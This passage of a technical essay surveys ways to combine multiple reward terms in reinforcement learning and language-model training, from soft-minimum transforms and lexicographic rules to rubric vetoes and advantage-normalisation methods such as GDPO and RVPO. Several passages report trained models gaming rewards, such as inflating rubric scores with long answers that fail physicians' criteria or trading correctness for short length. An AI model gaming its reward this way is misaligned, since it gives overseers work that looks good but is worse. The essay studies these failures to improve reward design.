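A concave transform flattens as a term rises, so gaining a unit on a high term raises the total less than losing a unit on a low term reduces it. Rolf's MORE (multi-objective reward exponential) sums −e^(−x) over the terms. With two terms, a small gain on the second raises the sum e^(x₁ − x₂) times as much as an equal gain on the first. The two gains therefore count equally at (4, 4), but at (10, 0) the gain on the second term counts about 22,000 times as much.

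MORE also limits how much a gain can raise the score, because each term's contribution is always below zero. An outcome with 0 on one floor scores below −1 however many parcels the other floor receives, so it ranks below (0.7, 0.7), which scores −0.993.

The drawback is that MORE gives very little credit for gains on a term that is already doing well. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion) to keep more of that credit. It transforms each term as follows and adds the results:

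- if x is above 0: ln(x + 1)
- otherwise: 1 − e^(−x)

The logarithm grows slowly but without limit, so a large enough gain can offset any loss. Offsetting a loss of 1 on one term requires a gain of about 4.6 on another, a loss of 2 requires about 594, and a loss of 3 requires about 194 million. The required gain depends heavily on the units. If the designer divides all scores by ten, the loss of 3 becomes 0.3, and a gain of about 4.2 in the original units offsets it.

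Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA in four small grid worlds against a rule that first brings a safety score up to a threshold and then maximises task reward. In one, an agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop and break one if it carries two at once. SFELLA learned this task faster than the threshold rule, though both eventually performed equally well. The threshold agent sometimes stalled while holding two bottles, because every way of finishing risked a breakage. The threshold rule did better in a box-pushing puzzle. When the researchers rescaled the safety reward by factors from 0.01 to 100, SFELLA did better in 5 of 16 settings and worse in 2.

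A later foraging test compared MORE with SFELLA. The agent needed both food and drink, and collecting one used up some of the other. An agent using a weighted sum settled on one of them, while MORE and SFELLA alternated. The researchers then added gold, and collecting it used up some food and drink. At the highest value of gold, SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for MORE, and ended with only slightly less food and drink. Once the value of gold passed a certain point, further increases made MORE visit it less often, because each extra unit added so little to its score. These results match the formulas, but they come from worlds with only a few locations.

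### Products and geometric means

The product x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ and its n-th root, the geometric mean, rank outcomes the same way when no term is negative. Economists call the geometric mean Nash social welfare when the terms are different people's outcomes. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) illustrates it with a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods. In the time it has left, the taxi can complete (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) rides. Only (1, 1) has a product above zero, but no weighted sum would select it.

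When every term is positive, a product allows plenty of compensation. It gives (4, 4), (8, 2) and (16, 1) the same score, because doubling one term offsets halving another. Suppose the robot's score is the number of parcels it delivers times the share of vases it leaves intact. Delivering 8 parcels with every vase intact scores 8, but delivering 17 and breaking half the vases scores 8.5.

Changing a term's units doesn't affect the ranking, since it multiplies every score by the same factor, but changing the term's zero point can. If the designer adds 10 to both terms, A's score becomes 20 × 10 = 200 and B's becomes 14 × 14 = 196, so A, the unbalanced policy, wins.

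Negative terms cause a worse problem, because two negatives multiply to a positive. An outcome of (−3, −4) scores 12, while (2, 5) scores 10. Once one term is negative, the agent can raise its score by making the other negative too. Designers who use products therefore usually keep every factor at or above zero.

El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation*, keep each factor between 0 and 1 when they train controllers for a four-rotor drone. They turn a penalty L into the factor w/(w + L), which is 1 when L is zero, 0.5 when L equals w, and close to 0 when L is much larger than w. They liken the geometric mean of these factors to a smooth logical AND. In simulation, six agents trained this way learned faster than six trained with a weighted sum, and their results varied much less from run to run. The researchers had searched extensively for good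 weights in the sum, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but it covers only one control problem.

A low factor also makes a product sensitive to noise. Suppose three factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. A measurement error of 0.1 in the last factor can double the product or reduce it to zero, but it changes the average by only about 0.03.

Some rewards for walking robots combine a sum and a product. If P is the sum of the positive terms and c the total penalty, the reward for a time step is

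P × e^(−c)

This reward is never negative, so a stumbling robot has no incentive to end the episode early by falling. The fourth section described a robot whose designers solved that problem by setting negative rewards to zero, which gave all large violations the same reward. The exponential still gives different rewards to moderate violations of different sizes. With P = 1, the reward is 0.22 at a penalty of 1.5 and 0.05 at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 30, it is so close to zero that the robot can hardly learn from small improvements.

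Doubling P offsets about 0.7 of extra penalty, so this form also permits compensation within a step. The robot can still benefit from concentrating its violations in a few steps. For example, a smooth gait that earns 1 on each of two steps totals 2. A violent gait that earns 3 on the first step, then has P = 1 and a penalty of 6 on the second, totals just above 3, whereas a plain sum would give it 3 + 1 − 6 = −2.

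### Strict priority and thresholds

A lexicographic rule compares policies on the first term and uses the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Gábor and colleagues studied this rule in reinforcement learning in 1998. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues extended it to modern algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which rank not harming humans above obedience and obedience above self-preservation.

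One method learns a separate prediction Qᵢ for each term. In each situation, the agent keeps only the actions whose Q₁ is within a tolerance τ of the best available. Among these, it keeps the actions with nearly the best Q₂, and so on. Without the tolerance, the first term would decide nearly everything, because learned predictions almost never tie exactly.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this method finds the right policy in finite problems if, among other conditions, the tolerance τ is smaller than every difference between two actions' true values in the same situation. A designer usually can't know that number in advance. For larger tolerances, they bound the final loss on the first term by τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, small losses can add up to a loss of 10. The tolerance therefore lets the policy give up some of the first term to improve later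 ones, but only up to this limit.

Unlike a constraint, a priority rule doesn't require the designer to know what level of safety is possible. The fifth section described a robot that breaks at least 0.2 vases per shift because of uneven floors, so it can never meet a limit of 0.1. Under strict priority, it would get as close to 0.2 as it can and then deliver as many parcels as that allows. But a robot that could reach zero would have to do so, even if the owner would accept an occasional breakage. The guarantee applies only to the final policy, not to the agent's behaviour while it learns.

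For neural network policies, Skalse and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers. Training improves the first objective, then improves the second while a constraint keeps the first close to the value it reached. Each update still optimizes a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that change during training.

A thresholded priority rule, like a one-sided penalty, gives the first term no extra credit above a set level. Among options that meet the threshold, the agent chooses by the second term. But under this rule, a small estimation error can cause a large loss. In an example adapted from *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025), the first term must exceed 8.8, and an option that misses this level loses 100 points. Option 1 is worth (10, 5) and option 2 is worth (8.5, 6). If the agent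 overestimates option 2's first term by 0.5, it chooses option 2 because that option appears to meet the threshold and score 6, while option 1 scores 5. Option 2's true score is −94. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, the same error could lower the agent's score by at most 0.5 points.

### Average first or score first?

All of these rules also depend on whether training averages outcomes before or after scoring them. Under the minimum, as the second section showed, the coin flip between the two floors beats B under scalarised expected return, which scores the average outcome of (5, 5), but loses under expected scalarised return, which scores each shift and then averages the scores. The other rules give the same reversal.

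| Rule | B, (4, 4) every shift | Coin flip, average first | Coin flip, score first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Product | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| MORE | −0.04 | −0.01 | −1.00 |
| SFELLA | 3.22 | 3.58 | 2.40 |

Averaging first lets the lower floor's good days make up for its bad ones, which is the same compensation across cases described in the previous section. The right criterion depends on the problem. In Ding and colleagues' example, a commuter may accept a few slow days in return for a shorter average journey. A patient choosing a treatment cares about the balance between cure and side effects in their own case, so the rule should score each outcome before averaging.

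Scoring each episode separately usually requires the agent to remember the rewards it has already gathered. Peng, Tian and Fain consider an agent that maximises the product of two totals and can add either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If the agent considers only future rewards, (1, 1) is better, because its product is 1 and the other's is 0. But if the agent has already gathered (0, 10), then (10, 0) is better, because it brings the totals to (10, 10), with a product of 100, while (1, 1) brings them to (1, 11), with a product of 11.

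The usual solution is an augmented state, which combines the current situation with the running totals. Let V(s, R, t) be the best expected final score from situation s, with totals R and t steps left. Without discounting, the agent can calculate it backwards from the end of the episode:

- with no steps left: V(s, R, 0) = W(R), where W is the rule, such as the product
- otherwise: V(s, R, t) is the highest expected value of V(s′, R + r, t − 1) over the available actions

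Here r is the step's reward vector and s′ is the next state. The rule applies only at the end, so a gain made early in the episode still affects later choices.

This calculation takes much more computation as the number of terms grows. Peng, Tian and Fain keep it manageable by rounding the totals to points on a grid. If each total can be any whole number from 0 to 100, two totals have about 10,000 combinations for each situation and number of remaining steps, and five have about 10 billion. Their guarantee covers a fixed number of terms and a smooth rule, so it doesn't apply to a threshold with a sudden jump.

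Vamplew and Foale note exceptions where the agent doesn't need running totals, such as tasks that give all the reward on the last step. Many language models are trained with this kind of reward.

A designer could also apply the rule to the reward at every time step, which Smith and colleagues mention as an option for their transforms. The minimum would then be useless for the delivery robot. The robot can be on only one floor at a time, so each delivery earns (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the minimum is 0 at every step.

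### Why agents fail to learn the right policy

Even when the rule expresses the right preference, a standard learning algorithm may not find the policy the rule favours. Ding and colleagues tested thresholded priority in Space Traders, a task with two decisions. A ship takes cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take an indirect route that always succeeds, a faster direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or an instant teleport that succeeds 85% of the time. The agent should find the fastest policy that completes the round trip at least 88% of the time.

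The best policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. The algorithm found it in only 1 of 20 runs. In 13 runs it chose the reverse order, which succeeds as often but takes 19.9 units. In 4 runs it chose the indirect route both ways, and in the other 2 it chose a policy that succeeds only 85% of the time.

The agent goes wrong at planet B, where it takes the direct route home because that route succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the threshold. It ignores the risk on the way out because a ship that reaches B has the same record of success whichever route it took. If both legs were direct, only 81% of trips would succeed, so the agent has to choose the slow, safe route out. To find that going out directly and taking the slow, safe route home is better, it would need to include trips on which the ship never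 reached B.

Noise made the results less predictable but wasn't the main cause. When the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, all 20 runs settled on the same wrong policy. They then gave the success term a value of −1 whenever the ship was lost, so that the running total at B reflected the risk of the outward route. All 20 runs then found the best policy. But all 20 failed again when the researchers added one more stop on the direct route, which made the loss come later, so a better reward can fix a particular environment without fixing the algorithm.

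Ding and colleagues also describe value interference, which can occur even when each episode is scored separately. The agent averages an action's outcomes before it applies the rule. If the action leads to (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) otherwise, the learned prediction is (5, 5). The minimum rule then gives the action a score of 5, although it scores 0 every time the agent takes it.

### Groups and vetoes in language model rewards

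Language model training increasingly uses rubrics, which are checklists that another model applies to each response. The usual reward is a weighted sum of the criteria that the response meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model on such a sum of medical criteria raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria written by physicians, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them requires that the referral not be buried in text.

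The proposed remedy, ProRubric, divides each checklist into two to five groups. A group earns credit only if the response meets every criterion in it, so its score is a product of zeros and ones. If the criteria are met independently with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the group's expected credit rises with pᵢ at a rate equal to the group's weight times the product of the other probabilities. In a group of five where the other four are each 90% likely, that product is about 0.66. If the model never meets one critical criterion, the product is zero for all the others, so easy advice in that group no longer earns credit. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that removes the group's credit.

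Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. This is good evidence that the aggregation contributed to the loss, since cutting the answers' length by 42% made almost no difference. The full method reached 35.0 on the rubric and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, far below the untrained model's 54.1. It still adds the groups' scores, so a model can make up for failing one group by passing another. A language model rather than a doctor judged the answers. In science, unlike medicine, the wording of the criteria mattered as well as the grouping.

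A veto is stricter, because one failed check removes the credit for everything else. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by a set of checks for known ways of gaming it:

reward = (rubric score) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Each s is 1 if the response passes its check and 0 if it fails. The aim is to make gaming the score "categorically unprofitable". The formula achieves this only for tricks that the checks detect, and only if the rubric score can't be negative. With a rubric score of −0.5, failing a check would raise the reward to zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, similarly removes credit for both the final answer and the rubric when a response makes a listed mistake.

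Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply the veto only to essential criteria. Each criterion has a score from 0 to 1. The reward is zero if any essential score is below 0.5, if two or more are at least 0.5 but below 1, or if the response is repetitive or mixes languages. Otherwise it is the weighted sum of all the scores. Additional criteria can therefore raise the reward only if the response meets the essential ones.

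The main drawback of a veto is that it gives no credit for partial progress. If all eight responses to a prompt fail, they all get zero, even if one came close. In GRPO, each response's score then equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by stretching the scores within each group before applying the veto. If every response falls short on an essential criterion but some do better than others, the stretched scores run from 0 to 0.5, so the best response just passes.

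The stretching also makes the veto depend on how the other responses score. Suppose the threshold for stretching is 0.5 and three responses have raw scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 1 on an essential criterion. The stretched scores are 0, 0.33 and 1, so the response with 0.6 fails when it would have passed without the stretching. On three training sets, the whole method raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on verifiable answers alone. This gain does not isolate the veto's effect, because the method changed the criteria and how they were checked as well as the aggregation.

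Checks can also be wrong, and under a veto a single mistaken failure is enough to reject a good response. If ten independent checks each wrongly fail a good response 5% of the time, only about 60% of good responses pass all ten. With the same errors, a weighted sum would lower a good response's score by 5% on average.

A designer can also switch between scores instead of multiplying them. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The reward was the safety score for risky prompts and for responses whose safety score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Greater helpfulness therefore can't offset a low safety score. On ordinary prompts, extra safety above the threshold adds no reward, so the model can give up its safety margin to become more helpful.

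None of these vetoes prevents compensation between prompts, because training still maximises the average reward across prompts. Suppose one model passes the checks on every prompt and averages 0.8 on the rubric. Another fails the checks on one prompt in ten, earning zero reward there, but averages 0.9 on the rest. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it does better on the training objective despite its failures.

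## Do reward signals also cancel inside the training update?

Reward signals can also cancel when the algorithm turns rewards into an update, even if the combined reward ranks responses as the designer intends. This step can discard differences between responses, and a gain on one term can offset a loss on another. How much this matters depends on whether the algorithm combines the terms before or after it compares the responses.

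GRPO, the language model method from the first section, adds up each response's reward terms before it computes the advantage. It then subtracts the group's mean total from the response's total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals.

### What GRPO loses by adding first

Suppose the model writes two responses to each prompt, and each response can earn 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for the right format. On one prompt the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. On another prompt the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71.

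*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) argues that the second prompt should produce a stronger update because its better response passes both checks. GRPO still identifies the better response in each pair, but it discards how much better that response is. All prompts update the same network, so a small margin on one prompt affects it as much as a large margin on another.

Their method, GDPO, changes the order of the steps. It normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, so the advantage of response j is

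Aⱼ = A₁ⱼ + A₂ⱼ + … + Aₙⱼ

With totals of 0 and 2, the better response gets an advantage of 0.71 for correctness and 0.71 for format, for a total of 1.41. With totals of 0 and 1, the two responses tie on one reward, so that reward contributes nothing and the better response gets 0.71. GDPO then rescales the advantages over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the update from growing with the number of rewards.

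A simpler fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which gives the better response 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. But when Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that calls software tools, the model failed to learn the required format and scored 0% on format in the final test, compared with 76.3% for GRPO and 80.7% for GDPO. GDPO also had the highest accuracy, at 32.8% against 30.2% for GRPO, averaged over five runs.

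Other groups have since rerun the comparison, with mixed results. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, confirm the benefit for tool calling, where GDPO raised format compliance from 81.0% to 97.1% on a model of the same size. On maths problems, however, GRPO produced slightly more answers that were both correct and within the length limit after 50 training steps, on all three models they tested. GDPO did much worse in *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026), where a 4-billion-parameter model solved 25.8% of maths problems before training and only 13.4% after GDPO, while GRPO on a weighted sum of the same rewards reached 39.0%. Almost all of the GDPO model's answers met the length limit, so it had improved on the easier reward while getting worse on the harder one.

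### A tie that separate normalisation leaves in place

Suppose one response is correct but badly formatted and the other is wrong but well formatted, so their scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both totals are 1, so GRPO gives both responses an advantage of zero. GDPO gives the first response 0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for format, and the second response the reverse, so both total advantages are again zero.

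Larger groups can have the same problem. If three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the GDPO formula gives all three an advantage of zero. The first reward contributes 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second contributes −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15. Liu, Dong and colleagues state that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case, which contradicts their formula.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. Equal weights give a correct, badly formatted answer the same reward as a wrong, well-formatted one. If the designer considers the two equally good, zero is the right update. If the designer would rather have the correct answer, the weights are wrong, and a weight of 2 on correctness would give that answer the higher reward.

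More data or a better advantage estimate can therefore recover a lost signal, but neither corrects a reward that favors the wrong trade-off. A better estimate may even help the agent learn that trade-off sooner. The search agent in the third section, for instance, could collect four easy rewards without answering correctly, and a more precise update would not have changed that.

GDPO also alters the exchange rate, which is easy to miss. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation has the same effect as giving it a weight, and this weight changes from prompt to prompt. Take a group of 16 responses in which 8 are correct and 15 are within the length limit. The only overlong response is correct. Under a plain sum it ties with a short, wrong response, because each scores 1. Under GDPO the rare length violation counts for much more:

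- correct but too long: 0.97 − 3.75 = −2.78
- wrong but short: −0.97 + 0.25 = −0.72

The update therefore favours the wrong answer over the correct one, although the designer gave the two rewards equal weights.

Liu, Dong and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained a model on maths with one reward for correctness and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 steps, under both GRPO and GDPO, the model learned to keep its answers short, while its correctness fell. On a larger model, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. The researchers then changed the reward so that a response earned the length point only if it was also correct, which meant that a short, wrong answer scored 0 and a long, correct one scored 1.

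The table shows their results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over five sets of maths problems. Before training, the model solved 68.0% of the problems on average.

| Length reward | Update | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | GRPO | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| Only correct short answers | GRPO | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| Only correct short answers | GDPO | 70.3% | 4.9% |

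Changing the reward improved accuracy only in combination with GDPO, and switching to GDPO helped more once the reward no longer gave credit for short, wrong answers. These differences are small but consistent with the two problems being separate. More answers exceeded the length limit under the new reward because it puts correctness first.

### Dropping responses with conflicting advantages

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, start from GDPO and remove responses whose advantages point in opposite directions. They propose two filters. The hard filter drops a response if one reward gives it a positive advantage and another gives it a negative one. The softer filter calculates how much of the signal survives the addition:

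surviving share = |w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ| / (|w₁A₁| + … + |wₙAₙ|)

If all advantages have the same sign, the share is 1. With equal weights, advantages of 1.2 and −0.8 sum to 0.4 out of a total magnitude of 2, so the share is 0.2. Advantages of 1.5 and −0.1 sum to 1.4 out of 1.6, a share of about 0.88. The filter keeps a response only if its share exceeds a threshold, which is 0.8 in most of the reported experiments.

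The method also multiplies each prompt's update by the fraction of its responses that remain, which reduces the update for prompts with many conflicts. If a quarter of the responses remain, the prompt already has a quarter as many contributions, and the multiplication makes each count a quarter as much.

Filtering doesn't recover the signals that cancelled. When two advantages cancel completely, the response's advantage is already zero, so dropping it changes nothing. When they cancel partly, the filter discards the remaining signal. Any benefit must therefore come from removing unreliable updates, which assumes that conflict between rewards is a sign of unreliability.

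That assumption is doubtful when the rewards represent a real trade-off. Suppose a response has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and the designer has given safety a weight of 10. GDPO gives the response a combined advantage of 1 − 10 = −9, which strongly discourages it. The hard filter drops the response, so the model gets no direct signal against something the designer wanted to discourage. The softer filter accounts for the weights and calculates a surviving share of 9/11, or 82%, so it just keeps the response at a threshold of 0.8.

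More generally, the hard filter keeps only responses on which all the rewards agree, so the model learns from examples that improve several terms together. This is useful as long as such improvements exist. On the Pareto front, only trade-offs between terms remain, and the filter removes those responses. The weights can't determine how to make these trade-offs either, because they don't affect which responses the filter keeps.

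Liu, Liu and colleagues tested a case of this kind. When they trained models for helpfulness and safety, conflicts persisted throughout training, whereas many faded in tool calling. Even so, the hard filter improved both average scores on most test sets. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the overall average rose from 5.60 with GDPO to 5.70 with the filter. This is some evidence that filtering doesn't sacrifice one goal for the other. But the same reward models produced both the training signal and the test scores, and an average can be high despite a few dangerous responses.

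The hard filter raised tool-calling accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points over the best competing method on three models trained with rewards for correctness and length. Each figure is an average over five runs. The filtered runs had standard deviations of 1.6 to 5.0 points, so the gains are no larger than the normal variation between runs. In the independent comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the hard filter performed about as well as GDPO. It was slightly worse on one tool-calling model, slightly better on the other, and equal or slightly worse on maths.

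### A soft minimum instead of the mean

Montero and colleagues keep the conflicted responses but change how their normalised rewards combine. They designed their method, RVPO, to prevent the constraint neglect described in the first section, which GDPO still permits. It replaces the mean with a soft minimum, a rule like those in the previous section but applied to scores that are relative to the group. If Zⱼ is a response's normalised score on reward j and M is the number of rewards, its advantage is

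A = −(1/k) ln[(e^(−kZ₁) + … + e^(−kZ_M))/M]

The parameter k controls how much the worst score matters. As k approaches 0, A approaches the mean of the scores, as in GDPO. As k grows without limit, A approaches the lowest score. For small k, A is roughly the mean minus k/2 times the variance of the response's scores, so A falls further below the mean when the scores are more uneven.

The formula also limits how much high scores can compensate for a low one. The advantage can exceed the lowest score by at most (ln M)/k. With k = 2, this margin is 0.35 for two rewards and 1.42 for 17, so adding rewards without raising k allows more compensation.

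Suppose a group contains four responses, one for each combination of passing and failing two checks. The table compares three rules. For GDPO, it uses the mean of the normalised rewards so that the scales match.

| Scores | GDPO | GD2PO, hard filter | RVPO, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | dropped | −0.53 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | dropped | −0.53 |
| (0, 0) | −0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

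RVPO thus pushes the model away from responses that pass only one check. It gives these responses the same advantage whichever check they pass, so it does not favour one kind over the other. Unlike GDPO's separate normalisation, RVPO mainly changes the objective, by adding a preference for balanced responses that is absent from a sum of the rewards.

Because the scores are relative, RVPO protects whichever reward a response does worst on compared with the rest of its group, even if other rewards are more important. If all 16 responses to a prompt fail a safety check, they get the same normalised score on it, however dangerous they are. If they all pass comfortably but one has a slightly lower safety score, that response can get a very low normalised score for a harmless difference.

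Montero and colleagues tested the method on medical questions with 5 to 17 criteria per prompt, using a language model to judge each criterion. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, they report five training runs per method. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical questions, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 on average, compared with 0.207 for GDPO. The gap was wider at the end of training, when the scores were 0.217 and 0.042, because GDPO's scores had fallen sharply.

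Other baselines came closer to RVPO. GRPO scored 0.242 when the judge gave each response a single overall grade, and the strict minimum scored 0.243. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviation of RVPO's results (0.017). The scores of 0.254 and 0.207 also come from the best of six checkpoints in each run, which favours methods that peak and then decline. At 3 billion parameters, RVPO and GDPO were almost level, at 0.180 and 0.178.

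A further weakness is that the researchers chose the schedule for k on the 7-billion-parameter model without a separate development set, then reused it for the other sizes. In single runs, raising k from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. In another single run, GDPO with weights applied after normalisation reached a final score of 0.213, so GDPO's default weights may have been part of the problem.

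Noisy rewards could also mislead a method that concentrates on low scores. To test this, Montero and colleagues replaced the judge's verdicts on one criterion with coin flips. This criterion's influence rose to 1.19 times an equal share under RVPO and 2.10 times under the strict minimum. They found no clear effect on the HealthBench score, but tested only independent errors on the smallest model. A judge that consistently prefers a certain phrase is a different risk, because a model can learn to exploit that preference.

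In tool calling, which had only two rewards, RVPO learned the format faster but didn't end up more accurate. It tied with GDPO at 71.9% on the smaller model and scored 80.4% to GDPO's 80.7% on the larger one.

### Weights that adapt during training

Other methods still sum the rewards but change the weights during training. They differ in how they treat a reward that gives most responses the same score.

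DVAO, from Jiang and colleagues, weights each normalised reward by its standard deviation within the group. This cancels GDPO's division by the same standard deviation, so the advantage becomes the response's total reward minus the group's mean, divided by the weighted sum of the separate standard deviations. Responses with equal totals still tie, and the original pairs with totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) again get the same advantages. The update changes in size, shrinking when the rewards conflict within a group. DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy on the maths problems where GDPO did so badly.

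In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) weight each reward by its standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean. They argue that once a model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which GDPO's normalisation inflates. In one of their examples, fluctuations of 0.05 become normalised scores of 1.41, large enough to reverse the order of two responses. Their weighting raised GDPO's tool-calling accuracy from 35.6% to 36.6% on one model and from 33.8% to 34.0% on another.

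Zheng and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They point out that a reward influences a group only if the responses differ on it. If each of the G responses in a group earns a pass-or-fail reward with probability p, the chance of this is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 16 responses per group, a reward that half of the responses earn varies within almost every group, while one that 99% earn varies within only about 15% of groups. For each reward, GDPO gives every group in which it varies the same total of squared advantages, so the second reward has much less influence across a whole batch. DARA multiplies each reward's advantages by a weight based on the share of groups in which that reward varies. The weight is the square root of the highest share for any reward divided by the reward's own share. It is about 2.6 for the second reward here, and DARA caps it, at 5 in its maths experiments.

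| Method | Weight when few responses earn the reward | Weight when nearly all earn it |
|---|---|---|
| DVAO | lower | lower |
| SAW | higher | lower |
| DARA | higher | higher |

Whether to reduce the weight of the remaining differences in a reward depends on what they mean. If a learned style score varies only between 0.95 and 1, the differences may well be noise. If one response in a hundred breaks a safety rule, the differences are the only remaining evidence of the rule, and reducing their weight would be a mistake.

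Giving them more weight can lower accuracy, though. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DARA brought 99% of training responses within the length limit after 50 to 56 steps, depending on the version, compared with 142 for GDPO. The version that amplifies positive and negative advantages equally also had the lowest rate of overlong answers on test problems, but it solved only 56.0% of them after 50 steps, compared with 57.5% for GDPO. The version that amplifies only positive advantages solved 58.3%. The untrained model solved 64.7%, so all of these methods gave up some accuracy for shorter answers.

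### Conflicts between gradients

The methods so far compare advantages, which are single numbers for each response. Gradient methods compare how each reward term would change the whole network. Two gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict when their dot product, g₁·g₂, is negative, which means a small step along one makes the other's objective worse.

PCGrad, which dates from 2020, is an early and influential method of this kind. Its designers developed it for networks that learn several tasks at once. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other:

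g₁′ = g₁ − [(g₁·g₂)/(g₂·g₂)] g₂

and the same for g₂ with the roles reversed. Suppose that g₁ = (2, 0) would increase the delivery robot's parcels and g₂ = (−1, 1) would reduce its breakages. Their plain sum is (1, 1), which is at right angles to g₂ and so, to a first approximation, has no effect on breakages. PCGrad changes the two gradients to (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose sum, (1, 2), improves both objectives.

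Projection works here because some update improves both objectives. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad reduces both to zero. This happens with the responses that scored (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the two rewards rank them in opposite orders by the same margin. Training can then stop at a point on the Pareto front that the designer would not have chosen, because the projection ignores how much of one reward the designer would trade for the other.

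CoMOGA (ICLR 2025) extends the idea to problems with safety limits. It treats both the improvement of each objective and the safety limits as constraints on the next update. It looks for an update that satisfies all of them, using a linear approximation of how each quantity will change. The safety limits are therefore not added to the task reward, where a high reward could offset them. CoMOGA is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy only in small problems where it can store a separate entry for every state, not with the neural networks used in the larger experiments.

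To compare gradients, the algorithm needs each term's contribution to the update. In robotics, researchers often train a separate critic for each term. A critic is a network that predicts future reward, like the value functions of MacGlashan and colleagues in the third section. Separate critics don't prevent cancellation by themselves. If the algorithm adds their advantages using the same weights as before, the total is the same as a single critic would give, apart from prediction errors, so the algorithm still needs a rule for conflicts. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, for example, uses a critic with a separate output for each objective and ranks the objectives by priority.

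He and colleagues note that gradient-based weighting requires several additional passes through the network at every training step. These passes take a lot of compute for language models, which is a large part of why recent work compares advantages instead. They also tested a gradient-based method, and its accuracy was close to that of their own (36.4% against 36.6% on the larger model with GDPO), so the main reason to compare advantages is to save compute rather than to get better results.

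### Cancellation that helps learning

Some cancellation inside the update is useful. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, although most tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* proposes that opposing updates from good and bad responses help separate the tokens that matter from those that don't.

The paper measures how the probability of each token changes in a single training step. Nearly half of the tokens move in the opposite direction from the one their response's advantage would suggest. To explain this, it approximates the change for token j as proportional to

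Aⱼ(gⱼ·gⱼ) + the sum of Aₖ(gⱼ·gₖ) over all other tokens k

where gⱼ is the gradient that makes token j more likely. A token therefore also responds to the advantages of other tokens in the batch. The influence is strong mainly when both tokens are the same and the model was unsure about each of them.

Suppose two correct responses have advantages of 1 and two wrong ones have advantages of −1. If all four begin with the same phrase, its updates add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. If a reasoning step appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, its updates add up to 1. The update therefore has little effect on the shared phrase but reinforces the step, even though nobody labelled either. When the researchers trained on correct responses alone, the update instead concentrated on formatting and other standard text.

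They also estimated the value of individual tokens by generating many continuations with and without each one. Tokens that training made more likely led to correct answers more often than tokens it made less likely, whether they came from good or bad responses.

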